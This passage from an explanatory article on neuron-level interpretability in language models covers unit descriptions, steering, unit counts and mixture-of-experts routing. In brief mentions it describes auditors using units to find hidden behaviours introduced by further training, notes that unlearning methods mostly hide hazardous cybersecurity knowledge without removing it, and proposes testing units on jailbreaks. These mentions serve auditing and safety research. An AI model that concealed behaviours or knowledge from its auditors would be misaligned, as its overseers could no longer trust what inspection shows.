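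This looks like progress on the kind of test that the 2023 explanations failed, but the two studies used different tools and models. Running the new agents on GPT-2 XL would help show how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions and how much from units that are easier to describe.

### What units add to the output

A description of when a unit fires can miss what the unit contributes. The "John" unit fires for both a password cracker and a Gospel, but the existing automated description of when it fires didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore studied the fixed vector that each unit adds to the residual stream, and used these vectors to revisit three objections to reading units.

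The most familiar objection is that units respond to unrelated things. The reply is that a unit has been found to rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. But even at a rate of 1%, a model that used 100,000 units on a token would have about 1,000 units adding a mixture.

Another objection is that the same direction might mean different things in different layers, which would make it hard to follow a computation through the model. Shone and Dunlap moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

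The remaining objection is that models spread facts over many units. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many units, though those units generally represent related concepts. Ablating any one of them would probably have little effect, as with the two bed detectors, so a small effect doesn't mean that a unit is irrelevant or unreadable.

### Units against trained tools

If units are readable, they should also be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this by using units to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the units based on their top passages, their descriptions and the concepts they add to the output, with no labelled examples or further training.

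| Task | Result for units |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering behaviour | About as good as trained methods |

The detection result resembles what Kantamneni and colleagues found for SAEs, whose elements also rarely outperformed an ordinary probe when labels were available. Someone with labelled examples should train a classifier. Units are more attractive when there are no labels, because they come with the model, while an SAE must be trained separately and reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly.

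Researchers can steer a model by adding a unit's column of output weights to the residual stream as a ready-made direction. Steering this way works, which shows that these columns have predictable effects. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the unit for the same purpose, which ablation can test.

Units also have an advantage for comparing two versions of a model, because further training usually leaves the network's layout unchanged and each unit can be matched with its counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had introduced. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous information, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the units helped show how.

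### How many units does a token need?

Keeping 7.8% of the activations in a very large model can still mean keeping a lot of units. When inneratom-ai measured how many units 23 open models need on each token, it allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9%, the same limit as in the Qwen experiment.

The pattern already described for Gemma 3, in which larger models need a smaller share of their units but a greater number, held in all four families of dense models, which use their whole MLPs for every token:

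| Family | Model sizes | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For the Qwen model, counting the always-on block raises the share of units kept to about 18%, but ranking all the units together would lower it to 12%.

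These numbers are consistent with the 200 units for subject–verb agreement, since that circuit has to preserve only one choice between two verbs, while 286,000 units preserve nearly everything the model predicts. Part of the increase in units may also come from the test itself, because larger models start with a lower loss and 2.9% therefore allows them a smaller absolute rise in loss. Some of their extra units presumably make the fine distinctions that lowered the loss.

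### The effect of sorting tokens into experts

Units may look clearer in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used sparse probes to compare the two kinds of model in *The Expert Strikes Back*. Units in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts for each token.

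One explanation is that the experts' units are more specialised. Another is that some of the apparent specialisation comes from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, the top examples for every unit in that expert will be code, even if the unit would also respond to many other kinds of text.

inneratom-ai found evidence for this in two mixture-of-experts models. Units seemed very selective when the study considered only the tokens that the router had sent to them. But when it used k-means to sort the same tokens into groups, the units looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent clarity came from the sorting. The study didn't run this check on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect there may be smaller.

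This may not matter much for explaining that particular model, because the unit's response to tokens that the router sends elsewhere has no effect on the output. It matters more for the general claim that units are clean, because a dense model has no router to separate the contexts. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

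### Unusual inputs

Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary text or simple templates, but many of the reasons for inspecting a model concern other kinds of input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that an explanation should make predictions in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than we could learn from reading the prompt. It suggests testing units on gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

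The experiments on BERT showed that an explanation drawn from one collection of text can fail on another. A jailbreak might likewise activate a unit in a way its description doesn't cover, or depend on many weak activations that hardly matter for ordinary text.

The same objection applies to learned dictionaries, perhaps more strongly, because an SAE also depends on the text used to train it. The SAE element that detected "living room" almost perfectly in English did much worse in French. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions helped a model write new text that activated units more strongly than any text in their collection, which suggests that the descriptions aren't just summaries of familiar examples. But the model wrote that text to fit the descriptions. A harder test would be to use the descriptions to simulate units on jailbreaks and see whether this still repairs most of the damage from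 ablation.
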